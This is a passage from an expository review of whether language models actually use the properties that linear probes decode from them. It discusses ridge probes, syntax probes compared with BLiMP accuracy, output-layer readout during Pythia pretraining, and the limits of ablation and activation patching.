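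A head can score well on held-out data even when the model doesn't use what it decodes. In a small transformer, the unpenalised head's held-out error was less than a tenth of the ridge head's, yet steering the model along its directions had almost no effect. Steering with the ridge head mostly worked. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ridge penalty λ by the effect of steering. Their theory explains why unpenalised heads fail but doesn't guarantee that ridge heads find what the model uses, and they tested only one large language model.

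### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

If models use the grammar that heads decode from them, one might expect models with more decodable grammar to judge grammaticality better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover each sentence's grammatical tree, then compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

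None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy (p = 0.12, 0.16 and 0.998). Among 13 grammatical phenomena, two of the probes predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words such as "himself" with what they refer to. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained a fourth probe to recover how similar words are in a set of context-free word vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This probe should capture nothing about sentence structure, but it significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so an isolated correlation for a syntax probe is weak evidence.

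They also compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", choosing "donate" over "donates" requires linking the verb to "guests". On three of four difficult sets, in about 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models, either the probe found the crucial link but the model chose wrongly, or the probe missed it but the model chose correctly. That is close to the rate expected if the two outcomes were unrelated.

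Agarwal and colleagues go too far in arguing that this makes the question of causal use premature. The models' overall accuracies ranged from roughly 78 to 86 per cent, which leaves little variation to predict, and every model could rely on the decoded tree while differing in accuracy for other reasons. The study does show that a probe's score is a poor substitute for testing behaviour. However, Belinkov cites evidence of a link between probe results and behaviour from Lovering and colleagues, who found that models' predictions tended to follow properties with short description lengths.

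### What the model's own output layer reads

At a language model's last layer, one can compare the head directly with what the model uses, since the vector for the latest word feeds only the output layer. That layer holds a list of weights for every word in the vocabulary. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "are" to "is" if

h·(w_are − w_is) > 0

The model can therefore choose correctly only if its vectors separate singular from plural along this difference, whereas a trained head can use any direction that separates them.

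*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked both what a head could decode and what the model used during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, about 0.4 per cent of the way through, a head could decode the subject's number almost perfectly, while the model's own choices between verb forms were still at chance. Heads trained on the prompt's words alone, or on random vectors, also stayed near chance. Output layers from other intermediate checkpoints did no better than the model's own output layer on the same vectors. The model's vectors therefore contained the subject's number before the model used it to choose the verb.

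The model's predictions lag behind the head's partly because the output layer has to learn too. When He and colleagues applied Pythia-1B's output layer from step 1,000 to its vectors from step 256, the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.5 nats per token. They also trained small models that differed only in the output layer's learning rate. The model's predictions caught up with the head by step 1,024 in most runs, but only by step 2,048 with the slowest output layer. Final losses were nearly the same. This experiment had one run per setting, and the lag is largest early in training, so the results don't imply that finished models have similar gaps.

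### What interventions can miss

Removing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. If polite texts are longer, the politeness direction will partly encode length, and the encoder's predictions may change because length information was lost. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. For coarse parts of speech, this raised accuracy to 97.3 per cent, above the original 94.1. The retrained layer can evidently use the labels to compensate for other losses, so a full recovery in accuracy doesn't prove that only the property was removed.

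If removing what the head decodes has no effect, the model may have another route to the same answer. Later layers could recompute politeness from the vectors of neighbouring words, or read it in a nonlinear form that the removal left in place. Activation patching, which copies a vector from one input into another, tests whether that vector is enough to change the answer. In a pretrained Mamba model, Jiang found that patching the vector at one layer restored about 97 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer on parity, although removing single directions had almost no effect.

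Interventions can also produce vectors that no real text would, and the model's response to these may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that such vectors can activate pathways the model otherwise never uses. Swapping in values from real inputs reduces this risk, but the combination may still be unnatural, such as a polite component in the vector for a rude text.

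A null result is more convincing when several kinds of intervention agree. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied vision-language models trained to produce intermediate vectors that match the relevant part of an image before answering. They set these vectors to zero, added noise to them, or swapped in vectors from another example. Accuracy never changed by more than about four points in any of five versions of the model, so the answers depended little on the vectors the models had learned to produce.

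### When it matters whether the model uses a property

Whether the model uses what the head decodes matters for any claim about how the model works, such as "encoder A relies on politeness to guess missing words". It also matters for changing a model's behaviour by editing its vectors, since editing a direction that later layers don't use has no effect.

Whether the model itself uses politeness doesn't matter when the researcher is choosing a frozen embedding for her rude-message filter, because only the filter has to use it. Belinkov and Ravichander et al. both consider this a sound use of probing. If she plans to fine-tune the encoder, she should compare encoders by fine-tuning them. Belinkov cites a study by Tamkin et al. in which the layers with the best probing scores were not always the ones that mattered most in fine-tuning.
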